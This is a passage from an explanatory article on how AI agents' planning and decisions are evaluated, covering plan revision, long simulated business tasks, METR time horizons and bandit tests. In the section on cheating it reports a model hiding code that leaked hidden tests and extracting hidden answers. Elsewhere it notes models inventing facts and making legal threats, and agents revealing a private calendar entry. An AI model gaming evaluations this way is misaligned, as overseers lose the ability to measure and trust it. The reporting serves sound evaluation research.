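The ToolSandbox figures are scores out of 100 for how closely the run matched the expected one, and the τ²-bench figures are average rewards. Revising the plan improved the result in all six rows. The runs with the first and revised plans used the same software, settings and environment, so the improvement must have come through the text of the plan.

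It is less clear why the revised plans were better. Revision used more computation, and the experiment did not compare it with other uses of the same amount, such as a second draft without criticism or a second attempt at the task. A more serious problem is that Gemini 3 Pro could see the hidden answers while it wrote its criticism, whereas an agent at work has no critic with the answers. For τ²-bench, these answers included a valid sequence of actions. Gemini's instructions forbade it to reveal the answers, but criticism based on them can convey much of their content without quoting them. For example, if the criticism is that a plan fails to establish whether a customer is eligible for a refund, the model can add that step.

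A separate experiment helps isolate the effect of computation, although it scored the plans without running them. Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) revised their plans under four conditions. The share of correct plans rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points when a model reviewed its own whole plan, and by 21.7 points when it also had definitions of the six error types. Criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share by 14.8 points without the definitions and 30.8 points with them.

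Extra computation alone therefore did little for these models, while giving them definitions of the six error types helped much more. But the judge marks plans by the same six types, so some of the gain may come from models writing to the judge's criteria. On next steps, self-review lowered correctness by 7.9 points without the definitions and 5.0 points with them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, in which a model abandons a sound answer.

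Large improvements in plans can also bring much smaller improvements in results, because agents can repair a bad plan as they go or fail to carry out a good one. On τ²-bench, revision nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans, from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. If each task earns either 0 or 1, at least 19% of the tasks succeeded with a first plan that the judge had rejected, and at least 14% failed with a revised plan that the judge had approved.

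### Whether agents follow their own plans

To separate bad plans from bad execution, an evaluator has to check whether the agent followed its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured three things: plan quality, which is how good the plan was when the agent wrote it; plan adherence, which is the share of planned steps the agent completed; and whether the agent carried out all the steps in the planned order.

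A grader who knows that a run failed can easily find a fault in the plan that nobody would have noticed beforehand. The judge model that scores plan quality therefore sees only the user's goal, the available tools and the first written plan. Its instructions forbid it to use the agent's actions, the tools' output, errors, later revisions or the final answer. It gives a score from 0 to 3 for qualities such as covering the goal, choosing suitable tools and ordering the steps sensibly. The judge is never the model that wrote the plan.

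A rule-based program checks whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order. In one household task, the plan is to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visits two countertops before it finds the mug, and the program ignores the extra visit because all the planned steps still occur in order. If the agent had skipped the cleaning, the run would have failed.

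Oota and colleagues ran three small or mid-sized open-weight models from 2026 on household tasks (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). They compared three arrangements:

- The agent works without a plan, in the usual loop of reasoning, acting and observing.
- The agent writes a plan and then works in the same loop, with the plan in its context but nothing to enforce it.
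- The agent chooses one of four types of plan, and a program built for that type controls the execution.

When nothing enforced the plan, agents often departed from it. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, only 12.1% to 44.6% of runs completed the planned steps in order, depending on the model and benchmark. Rates on WebArena were higher, from 42.2% to 67.9%. Rates were lower for longer plans. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Mind2Web, the rate fell from 39.2% for plans of four or five steps to 31.2% for six or seven and 10.0% for eight to ten.

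If the chance of completing each step were always about 81%, the rates would be 39%, 26% and 15%, close to the actual ones, so the decline does not necessarily mean that agents drift further from longer plans. On ALFWorld, though, the decline is steeper than this calculation predicts. The check is also uncertain. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

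Following a plan is not always right, either. If the plan sends an agent to the fridge for a tomato and the tomato is not there, the agent should look elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on ALFWorld show how loosely quality, adherence and success can be connected:

| Type of execution | Plan quality (0–3) | Runs that completed the full plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in context, not enforced | 2.84 | not measured this way | 48.0% |
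| Fixed plan, no revision | 2.75 | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest | 2.84 | 100% | 63.3% |
| Subgoals given to separate workers | 2.72 | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Several candidate plans, best run chosen | 2.53 | 98.5% | 91.8% |

Step-by-step execution completed every plan, probably because it rewrites the remaining steps as it goes. However, it solved fewer tasks than the arrangement with separate workers, which completed the full plan in little more than a third of runs. The less successful types of execution also had the plans with the highest quality scores. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success was never above 0.181, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One likely reason is that most of the average scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. Another is that an agent in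 an unfamiliar house writes its plan before it has found the objects it needs, such as a mug, so two equally sensible plans may have very different results.

The rise from 48.0% to 91.8% is the study's most striking gain, but it compares one attempt with several. With several candidate plans, the agent carries out about three on average, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the most promising run. Oota and colleagues therefore gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same kind of judge. The agent with candidate plans still did better on ALFWorld, by 11.7 to 38.1 points depending on the model, so the extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. On SWE-bench Verified, assigning subgoals to workers raised DeepSeek's success rate from 36.0% with an unenforced plan to 44.2%. The programs that hold the agent to its plan also divide the work and manage what each part of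 the system sees, so the gains cannot be credited to adherence alone.

Simply putting a plan in the agent's context did little to improve performance. It raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 44.0% to 48.0% but lowered it on SWE-bench Verified from 38.4% to 36.0%. The models also did not show good judgement about which type of plan a task needed. When Oota and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the overall proportions the same, the shuffled choices did about as well as the original ones.

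### Revising the plan as facts come in

*PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's revisions to its plan, which neither a whole-plan test nor a check of adherence to the first plan can measure well. It has 214 tasks in 12 everyday domains, with 94 tools that return stored data. The requests never include the user's preferences, so the agent has to infer them from 15 to 25 earlier conversations in which, for example, a liking for iced coffee comes up in passing.

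Suppose the user wants to plan a Saturday with a friend. The agent first writes a plan, perhaps a park followed by a café that serves iced coffee. It then calls tools and must update the plan after each result. If the forecast is for rain, a good update replaces the park and keeps the café. A judge model scores the first plan and the updates on whether they respect the user's preferences and on six quality criteria, such as whether the remaining steps are feasible and still cover the goal. It scores the tool calls only on whether their inputs respect the user's preferences.

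Lai and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026. On average, 31.9% of first plans passed every criterion, but only 7.0% of runs had updates that did. The rates for first plans and updates were 60.3% and 13.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 44.5% and 7.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 59.6% and 0.7% for Grok 4.5. The exact ranking is uncertain because most models' percentages fit a total of 146 tasks, the number the benchmark classes as hard, while those of two models fit all 214.

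Lai and colleagues conclude that updating is the main bottleneck. However, a run passes on updates only if every update meets every criterion, whereas it has only one first plan to get right. If a run has ten updates and each has an 82% chance of passing, all ten will pass in about 13.7% of runs, which is GPT-5.6 Terra's score. Its individual updates could therefore be better than its first plans.

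Comparing updates with tool calls is fairer, since both must be right throughout the run. On preferences alone, an average of 77.5% of runs passed for tool calls and 18.8% for updates. This supports the view that updating is harder for the models, though an update also has more ways to fail. A tool call only needs the right inputs, while an update must keep the preferences that still apply, change the plan to match them, carry them into the next actions and avoid violating any.

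Lai and colleagues also found a trade-off in the separate scores when they gave two of the models help remembering preferences. One method keeps a profile of the user and revises it after each turn. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it raised the share of correct first plans from 4.1% to 39.0% and the share of runs with fully correct updates from 6.2% to 21.9%. On the same tasks, however, the share of runs in which every tool call respected the user's preferences fell from 90.7% to 70.6%.

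## Long tasks scored by their outcome

In PDEU-Bench, an agent gets new information after every tool call and can correct its plan at once. On a long task, an agent may act for weeks of simulated time before it learns that an early decision was wrong, and by then it has spent money or made other decisions that depend on the first. Planning therefore matters more on long tasks. Evaluators usually score these tasks by the final result, such as the money left in a company's account or whether a repaired program passes its tests.

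A task can also take a long time without needing a plan. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

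### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its error rate halves to one step in 200, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. If real runs worked this way, a gain of only half a percentage point on a next-step test could double the length of task that an agent can manage.

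But agents can often undo their errors. Suppose another agent makes an error on 3% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of them. Only 0.15% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, so it completes 100 steps about 86% of the time (ignoring the extra steps that repairs take). It makes three times as many errors as the first agent and still succeeds more than twice as often. An evaluator therefore cannot predict how a long run will end from the error rate per step alone.

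The formula can also be too optimistic, because some errors are permanent and an agent that has misunderstood its situation may repeat the same mistake many times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR suggested that agents often had the skills and knowledge for single steps but struggled to string many steps together. Either accumulating errors or a poor ability to notice them would explain this.

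### A company run for a year

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year. The company starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and it earns money by completing contracts for six clients. The agent chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and decides when to move the clock forward. Completing a contract builds the client's trust, which can cut the work on later contracts by up to half. It also permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so if a company completes many low-paying contracts, its wage bill may grow faster than its income.

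About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who at least triple the work once the agent has accepted. Their contracts pay well, and the simulation never identifies these clients. The agent has to work out who they are by comparing the amount of work before and after it accepts, or by noticing whose contracts keep failing. It also has to record what it learns in a notes file, because it can see only that file and its last 20 turns.

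Suppose a contract needs 900 units of work within a week, and the eight employees together complete 30 units an hour. Working nine hours a day, they finish in a little over three working days. If the client triples the work to 2,700 units, they need ten working days and miss the deadline. An agent can also cause such a failure itself. If it accepts four honest contracts at once and splits the employees' time between them, each contract advances at 7.5 units an hour and takes more than 13 working days, so all four fail, though all would have succeeded if the agent had accepted them one after another.

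The table shows six of the 12 models, all of which have since been overtaken by newer ones.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes written per 100 turns | Average contracts under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
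| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Only the top three consistently made a profit. Two others did so on average, and the remaining seven lost money.

Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the dishonest clients by about turn 25 and kept a list of them, but in one run it accepted a contract from a client on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had good ideas but did not follow them. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for whether its employees could meet a deadline, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that its money would last about a month, and later, with enough left for six days, accepted a contract from a client whose contracts had always failed. These agents resemble the ones that kept searching a source they had already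 judged useless.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn, assigning all eight employees to each contract. It accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients, and all 12 failed. It still finished with nearly four times as much money as Sonnet, because it completed enough other work to cover the losses. Its routine also happened to avoid understaffing, Sonnet's most common mistake. Anyone who looked only at the final balance would conclude that Flash was a much better planner than Sonnet, even though Sonnet had worked out how to plan.

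The instructions may have contributed to Sonnet's losses. They told every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, but also warned that employees would split their time. Sonnet took the advice much too far, averaging more than seven contracts at once. Still, the benchmark partly measures whether a model can tell when to disregard advice in its instructions, which is a different skill from estimating a deadline.

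He et al. call the use of notes the strongest predictor of success. The top three models wrote many notes, but Sonnet lost money despite writing them more often than GLM-5. Stronger models may also write more notes and make better decisions for the same reason. Rerunning the models without notes would show how much the notes help.

### What three runs can establish

He and colleagues ran each model with three different seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million but finished one run with $750,000, so its other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. The standard error of its average is therefore at least $260,000, and its $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is no evidence that it is the better model.

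The bankruptcy counts for individual models are also weak evidence. A model that goes bankrupt in half of all runs still has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three in a row. Pooling runs across models gives stronger evidence. None of the nine runs by the top three models ended in bankruptcy, compared with 14 of the other 27. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the top three were selected using these same results, but a gap this large is unlikely to be pure luck.

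He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect dishonest clients. There were 14 bankruptcies, and six would be 43% and seven would be 50%, so the figure may instead describe missed deadlines, whose causes they also counted.

Four of the models also ran with longer memories. Three did best when they could see their last 30 turns instead of 20, and none did best with the longest memory. GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds were 123% higher with 30 turns than with 20, but it had gone bankrupt in two of its three runs with 20 turns, so one more run surviving could have produced much of that increase.

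Cost was not a serious obstacle to running more seeds. The 36 main runs cost about $460 in model fees, most of it for Opus, so 30 seeds per model would have cost about $4,600.

### Vending machines and hidden rules

YC-Bench's main inspiration was Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, dealing with suppliers, missed deliveries and dissatisfied customers. According to He and colleagues, all the models tested fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered. Models also invented facts and made legal threats.

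Vending-Bench and YC-Bench differ mainly in how soon the agent learns about a mistake. If it sets a bad price in Vending-Bench, sales drop the next day, so an agent that keeps the price has failed to act on evidence it already has. In YC-Bench, a bad contract may look profitable until its deadline, and the agent then has to work out whether the client, the choice of employees or the number of other contracts caused the failure. Vending-Bench is therefore a better test of whether an agent stays coherent, while success in YC-Bench depends more on learning from delayed results.

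In UltraHorizon, another benchmark from 2025, agents explore unfamiliar environments and try to discover their hidden rules over a long series of actions. An agent running a business can make money with a crude routine like Gemini 3 Flash's without understanding why some contracts fail. Such a routine would be little help in UltraHorizon, where the agent has to state the rules.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

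Scores from these simulations can't be compared directly with results on other tasks. It is unclear, for example, whether a score of $1.27 million in YC-Bench is more impressive than repairing a large program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to give results a common unit, human working time.

METR uses more than 100 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long most of these tasks take, it pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. An agent attempts each task six times.

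METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, four times shorter than its 50% horizon.

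The time horizon is based on how long tasks take professionals who start without any knowledge of the project, not experienced employees. METR compares these professionals to new hires or freelancers. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can work unsupervised.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's tasks have since become too short for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

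### When the agent cheats

Scoring by outcome assumes that an agent can reach the correct result only by doing the task. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

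| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first figure suggests a horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it. Only a few of METR's tasks are this long, so each has a large effect on the upper end of the curve.

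None of the three ways of scoring attempts that involved cheating shows whether the agent could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the agent would never have solved the tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that the tasks were no harder than the others, but an agent may well cheat more often on tasks it cannot solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

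METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. The rate of cheating may depend on the test's instructions and wording as well as on the model's disposition to cheat.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. For example, when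 models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

### Task length and judgement

A time horizon measures judgement together with everything else that takes people time. Converting a large program to another language might take someone four hours but involve few difficult decisions. Finding an intermittent fault might also take four hours, with nearly all the work being deciding what to test. Both count as four-hour tasks, but an agent that writes code quickly and knows both languages could pass the first while being poor at deciding what to do next.

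METR's tasks also leave out many situations that require judgement. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

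In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates from internal data that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By this estimate, agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR's most cautious estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours.

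In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The comparison shows, as METR also says, that a benchmark horizon cannot be applied directly to a company's work. But the gap may not be due to poor judgement, since OpenAI itself estimated both task length and success, and an agent may fail on real work because nobody told it something that every researcher in the team knows.

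A task's type can affect success at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Passing once and passing every time

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, which an average success rate does not show. It uses 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The tasks are based on more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants, and each has a workspace of realistic files, some outdated or irrelevant. The study ran 12 models in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in every combination. An attempt passes only if it meets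 every criterion for the task.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases and at least one in 75.1%. If its attempts were independent, those last two figures would be about 24% (0.625³) and 95%. The three published figures are enough to work out how often it passed zero, one, two or three times.

| Passes in three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | GPT-6 Astra |
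|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

After passing a task once, Astra has about an 86% chance of passing another attempt at the same task, compared with about 23% after failing it once. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and trying again is much less useful than the average success rate suggests, even if the user can recognise a good result.

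METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts in a row would all succeed on only one task in 64. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't.

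These results are also evidence against the simple formula for accumulating errors. If most failures came from random slips at a constant rate, the agent would slip at different points in different attempts and would rarely fail every attempt at a task of moderate length. When an agent always fails the same task, the task probably contains something specific that it cannot do, does not notice or consistently misjudges. The test may also be faulty.

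ShellBench's dinner task shows how a scoring rule can produce consistent failures. The agent has to recommend one restaurant that four people can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but an email shows that a private party has booked it. Another has a reservation available, but at the more distant of its two branches. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Agents were also asked which files had settled the budget and timing, and 331 answers failed only because they didn't name all of those files. Those answers received the same score as one that recommended the restaurant booked for the private party.

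Koc and colleagues therefore rescored the results without the criteria for naming sources and handling outdated information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 47.0% to 64.1%. The omissions were still failures to do what the user had asked, but an agent's choice of restaurant shows more about how well it weighs conflicting evidence than its overall pass rate does.

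The median ShellBench run also lasts only 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so failures in runs of several hours may be less concentrated. Grading may have affected the pattern too. When the judge model repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Random errors of this kind would make Astra look less consistent than it is.

Results that repeat in one harness may not carry over to another. Astra's pass rate was 65.3% in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Across all five harnesses, the two models were 0.6 points apart. A different selection of 100 tasks could easily reverse a lead that small.

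An agent can make a bad decision and still reach a correct result. Across all models, 26,151 attempts met every criterion for correctness, but 9.9% of these failed a safety criterion. In the clinic task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a suitable appointment, but the agent must not mention that entry in its reply. An evaluator who checked only the time of the appointment would give full marks to an agent that had revealed the entry.

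## Scoring a single decision

To score one decision from a long run, an evaluator needs to know what each option was worth when the agent chose. In simple cases, the evaluator can work this out with a little arithmetic.

### Expected value, regret and the value of information

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a broken program has two possible repairs. Fix A takes one hour and works with probability *p*, while Fix B takes three hours and always works. A half-hour diagnosis would show which one is needed. We measure each result in hours of work, so the best option has the lowest expected time.

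| Option | Expected hours | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply B at once | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Try A, then B if A fails | 1 + 3(1 − *p*) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Diagnose, then apply the right fix | 0.5 + *p* + 3(1 − *p*) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Diagnosing is the best choice when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the agent should try A first. Below 0.25, A is so unlikely to work that the agent should skip the diagnosis and apply B.

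At *p* = 0.6, trying A first has no regret, diagnosing has a regret of 6 minutes, and applying B at once has a regret of 48 minutes. Regret is more informative than marking each choice right or wrong, because diagnosing is a much smaller mistake than applying B at once.

The value of information is the improvement in expected value that an agent would get from learning something before it chooses. It is zero if the information could not change the agent's choice. At *p* = 0.6, an agent that already knew which fix was needed would take 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 hours on average. Without that knowledge, its best choice takes 2.2 hours on average, so the information is worth 24 minutes. A 30-minute diagnosis takes longer than it saves, but it is worth asking a colleague who knows the answer and replies within ten minutes. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this reasoning, which decision theorists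 developed in the 1960s, to when an agent should question its user.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

At *p* = 0.6, trying A first is the right decision, but A fails four times in ten. The repair then takes four hours, longer than either of the other options, so an evaluator who graded by outcome would rate the best decision as the worst. At *p* = 0.2, trying A first has a regret of 24 minutes, but it works one time in five. The same evaluator would then rate it as the best decision, because the agent finishes sooner than it could have by any other route.

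Averaging over many runs removes the effect of luck, but slowly. When *p* = 0.6, trying A takes half an hour less than diagnosing if A works and half an hour more if it fails, so it saves six minutes on average. An evaluator would need about 100 paired runs before that average was twice its standard error, and the same decision rarely comes up 100 times in real work. Even with enough runs, an agent might reasonably choose to diagnose to avoid the four-hour case. That choice would reflect a disposition, risk aversion, rather than a mistake in arithmetic.

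People find it hard to ignore the outcome of a decision even when they know they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same effect.

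### Do models weigh costs against information?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests this trade-off with a puzzle called Pandora's Box. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can commit to a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor γ. Suppose the boxes' chances of containing the prize are 50%, 25% and 25%. Committing to the most likely box at once is worth 0.50 on average. If γ is 0.9, checking the boxes in order of likelihood is worth about 0.86, so the model should check. If γ is 0.4, checking can't yield more than 0.40, so the model should commit.

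Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the reference strategy in 94% of 100 puzzles when its prompt included the probabilities and its reasoning was switched on. With the probabilities still included but reasoning off, it did so in 20%. With reasoning on but no probabilities, it did so in 23%, which is weak evidence about its judgement because nobody can tell which box to check first without knowing the probabilities.

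The reference strategy is also flawed. As Ding and colleagues state it, the rule is to commit only when the most likely box has a probability above γ. In the example above, with γ at 0.55, the rule requires checking, even though checking is worth about 0.43 and committing is worth 0.50. The average reward is a safer measure because it does not depend on the rule. With the probabilities and reasoning, the model earned 0.625, close to the reference strategy's 0.649. Without reasoning, it earned 0.436.

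In a more realistic task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look it up for a discounted reward. Looking it up is the better choice when the chance of a correct answer afterwards, multiplied by the discount, is higher than the chance of answering correctly from memory. With reasoning off, Qwen looked up 97.7% of the questions and had the highest accuracy of any setup, 61.9%, but its average reward was 0.244. With reasoning on, it looked up 61.4%, and its accuracy fell to 50.1% while its reward rose to 0.283. Scoring only the answers would therefore have favoured the model with reasoning off, which looked up nearly every question despite the discounted reward.

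The model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, differing from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction cut the difference to about 3 points, but giving the model the corrected estimates raised its reward only slightly, to 0.293. In a third task, which involved reading data files, Qwen always ran a test before trying its code, whether the penalty for testing was small or large. Training it on rewards that included the penalty did not change this. Scoring only the final answer would have missed the problem, since the trained model was correct 99.7% of the time.

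### Repeated choices with unknown payoffs

In these puzzles, a single check settles a fact, whereas a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, tests whether an agent can learn from noisy results. The agent faces several buttons, each with an unknown average payoff, and presses one at a time for a fixed number of rounds. It has to balance trying buttons it knows little about (exploration) against pressing the one with the highest average payoff so far (exploitation). *DORA Explorer* (2026) calls the bandit a minimal "unit test" for ways of exploring.

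The usual score is cumulative regret:

R = Tμ* − E[μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T]

where *T* is the number of rounds, μ* is the average payoff of the best button, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average payoffs of the buttons the agent pressed. If the best button pays 0.7 on average and the agent presses a 0.5 button in ten of its 50 rounds, its regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The formula uses true averages, so an agent gains nothing when a bad button happens to pay well.

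A standard method for playing bandits is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It first tries every button at least once. After that, it adds a bonus to each button's observed average and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent presses that button more often. A common version is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed the button. Suppose that after 22 rounds one button has averaged 0.6 over 20 presses and another 0.5 over two. Their totals are about 1.16 and 2.26, so UCB picks the second, which has the lower average but might easily be better.

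*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models, released in 2024 with up to 27 billion parameters, on such tasks. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 6.5 buttons on average, even when they reasoned before each choice. Without reasoning, all the models tried about 2.5. They settled on the best of the first few buttons they tried. The smallest model repeated whichever button appeared most often in its history, regardless of its reward.

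Leaving buttons untried isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, because UCB must spend its first 20 rounds trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short run. It also follows from the value of information, since an agent gains less from finding a good button when few rounds remain to press it. The number of buttons tried can therefore help to identify greed, but regret is the better score.

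The names of the options can also influence a model's choice. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three buttons with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 and varied only the labels. The helpful version called the best button "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and the misleading version swapped those two labels. The table shows cumulative regret as a share of the maximum, so an agent that always pressed the worst button would score 1.

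| Agent | Random labels | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With misleading labels, Qwen and OLMo scored much worse than the 0.5 expected from pressing buttons at random. It is reasonable to trust a label like "Highest" at first, since such labels are usually accurate. But a payoff of 25 gives the agent no evidence for or against the label until it has another payoff to compare it with, which one press of another button would have provided. An agent that chooses well between unnamed options may therefore choose badly when one of them sounds promising, as options in real work often do. The models also explored far more when all the payoffs were negative, although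 the differences between the buttons were the same.

### Stating the right rule and acting against it

An agent may explore too little because it reasons wrongly about which option to try, or because it fails to act on correct reasoning. To distinguish the two, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, calculate the values it needs and then act on them. The model's reasoning identified the correct button in 87% of steps. When it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

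Under these definitions, the best button overall and the best of those tried can differ only while some button remains untried, so the model's main failure was avoiding buttons it had never pressed. In another of the study's experiments, the software made Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, and the model performed almost as well as UCB. This supports the same reading, because it shows that the model could use the information once it had it.

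Later studies found similar gaps in other settings, with varying causes:

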